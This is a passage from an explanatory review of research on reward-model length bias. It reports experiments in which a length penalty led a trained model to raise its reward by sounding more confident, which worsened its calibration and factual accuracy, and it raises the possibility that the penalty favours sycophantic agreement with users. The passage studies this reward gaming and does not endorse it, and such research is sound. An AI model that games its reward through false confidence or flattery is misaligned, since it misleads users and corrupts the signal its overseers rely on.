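In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting one bias can push training towards another. For example, a reward model might give higher scores to both long answers and confident ones. A length penalty removes the benefit of writing more, but the model being trained can still raise its score by sounding confident. Cutting phrases like "I may be wrong" makes an answer sound more confident and also shortens it.

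They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times.

| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

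AUROC here is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. The penalised model became more confident, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, and it got fewer facts right. Its score on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

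This is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but the reason is less certain. The 15-point loss on TriviaQA may come from the shorter answers themselves, which give the model less room to work towards a fact. Yamamoto and Kawahara's model, which recalled the story before answering, gained accuracy by writing more. The length-penalty experiment also used reinforcement learning on one small model, so the size of the effect may be quite different with preference pairs.

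A simplified version of their mathematics shows how such a shift can escape notice. Suppose the reward is a times length plus b times confidence, both measured in standard deviations, and let ρ now stand for the correlation between the two in the reference model's answers. If both follow bell curves, the best model for this reward moves average confidence by

$$\frac{b+\rho a}{\beta}$$

The formula includes the term ρa because a reward for length also favours whatever tends to come with length. Hedged answers are longer, so suppose ρ is −0.5, and let a, b and β all be 1. Confidence then rises by 0.5. A correction that removes length from the reward sets a to 0, and confidence rises by 1 instead, even though the reward model's weight on confidence hasn't changed. A developer who tested the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers would find the length bias gone and see no other change.

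Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer is known. This is because the outcome also depends on the model being trained, which is not part of the fixed set. To tell whether a correction worked, developers have to optimise the model against the corrected reward and then measure several features of its new answers.

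Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported all the evidence needed to show that a correction works. None measured the confidence of the trained model's answers, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect it. Most of the corrections are therefore unproven, though not shown to have failed. Quality did fall in at least one setting for five of the works, and for two of those the drop appeared when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method.

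Correcting for length might also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO experiment.

### Reward models that penalise padding

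Some reward models now seem to be overcorrected for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words. It then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often at either length.

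| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long solution wins, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones and mostly picked the longer text. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute the drop to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length, but they did not test this by training models with and without that curation. The padded solutions may also have been less clear, which might be a reason to like them less, but not to prefer a wrong answer.

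On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, the scores of the newer models Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B still rose with length, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.37 respectively. The same reward model can thus penalise padding in mathematics and score longer answers higher elsewhere, so a single length correction for all prompts is likely to be wrong for some of them.

Lamparth and colleagues tested a published method that adjusts rewards for length across a whole dataset. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Balancing the whole dataset also failed in the AI-flavor study, where the preference remained in the comparisons used for training.

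### The case for correcting length anyway

Fein and colleagues' own correction adjusts the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for long solutions and for short ones, and treat the difference as the direction that encodes length. They then remove the component along that direction from each answer's activations before the model scores the answer. As the last column of the table shows, this brought the newer models' results on long solutions closer to their results on short ones.

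The correction did little harm elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to math problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. When the directions were recomputed from AlpacaEval answers, length-controlled win rates improved for four of the five models. These changes are small, and the two papers aren't independent evidence because they share their lead authors. But the results suggest that removing a length bias doesn't have to make a reward model worse.

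Not correcting for length also causes problems. OpenChat and T-Tech's model both padded their answers when there was no length penalty, and both gave shorter answers and scored higher on benchmarks when there was one.

Lamparth and colleagues don't argue against corrections either, but they recommend testing each one on at least two starting models and tracking the length, confidence and flattery of the new answers as well as their correctness. In their own experiment, such a check would have revealed the drop on TriviaQA, and a developer could then have lowered the penalty. Checking length alone can be enough to catch a bad run. The AI-flavor study set an acceptable range for essay length before training, which ruled out the 75-character model before anyone compared its essays.
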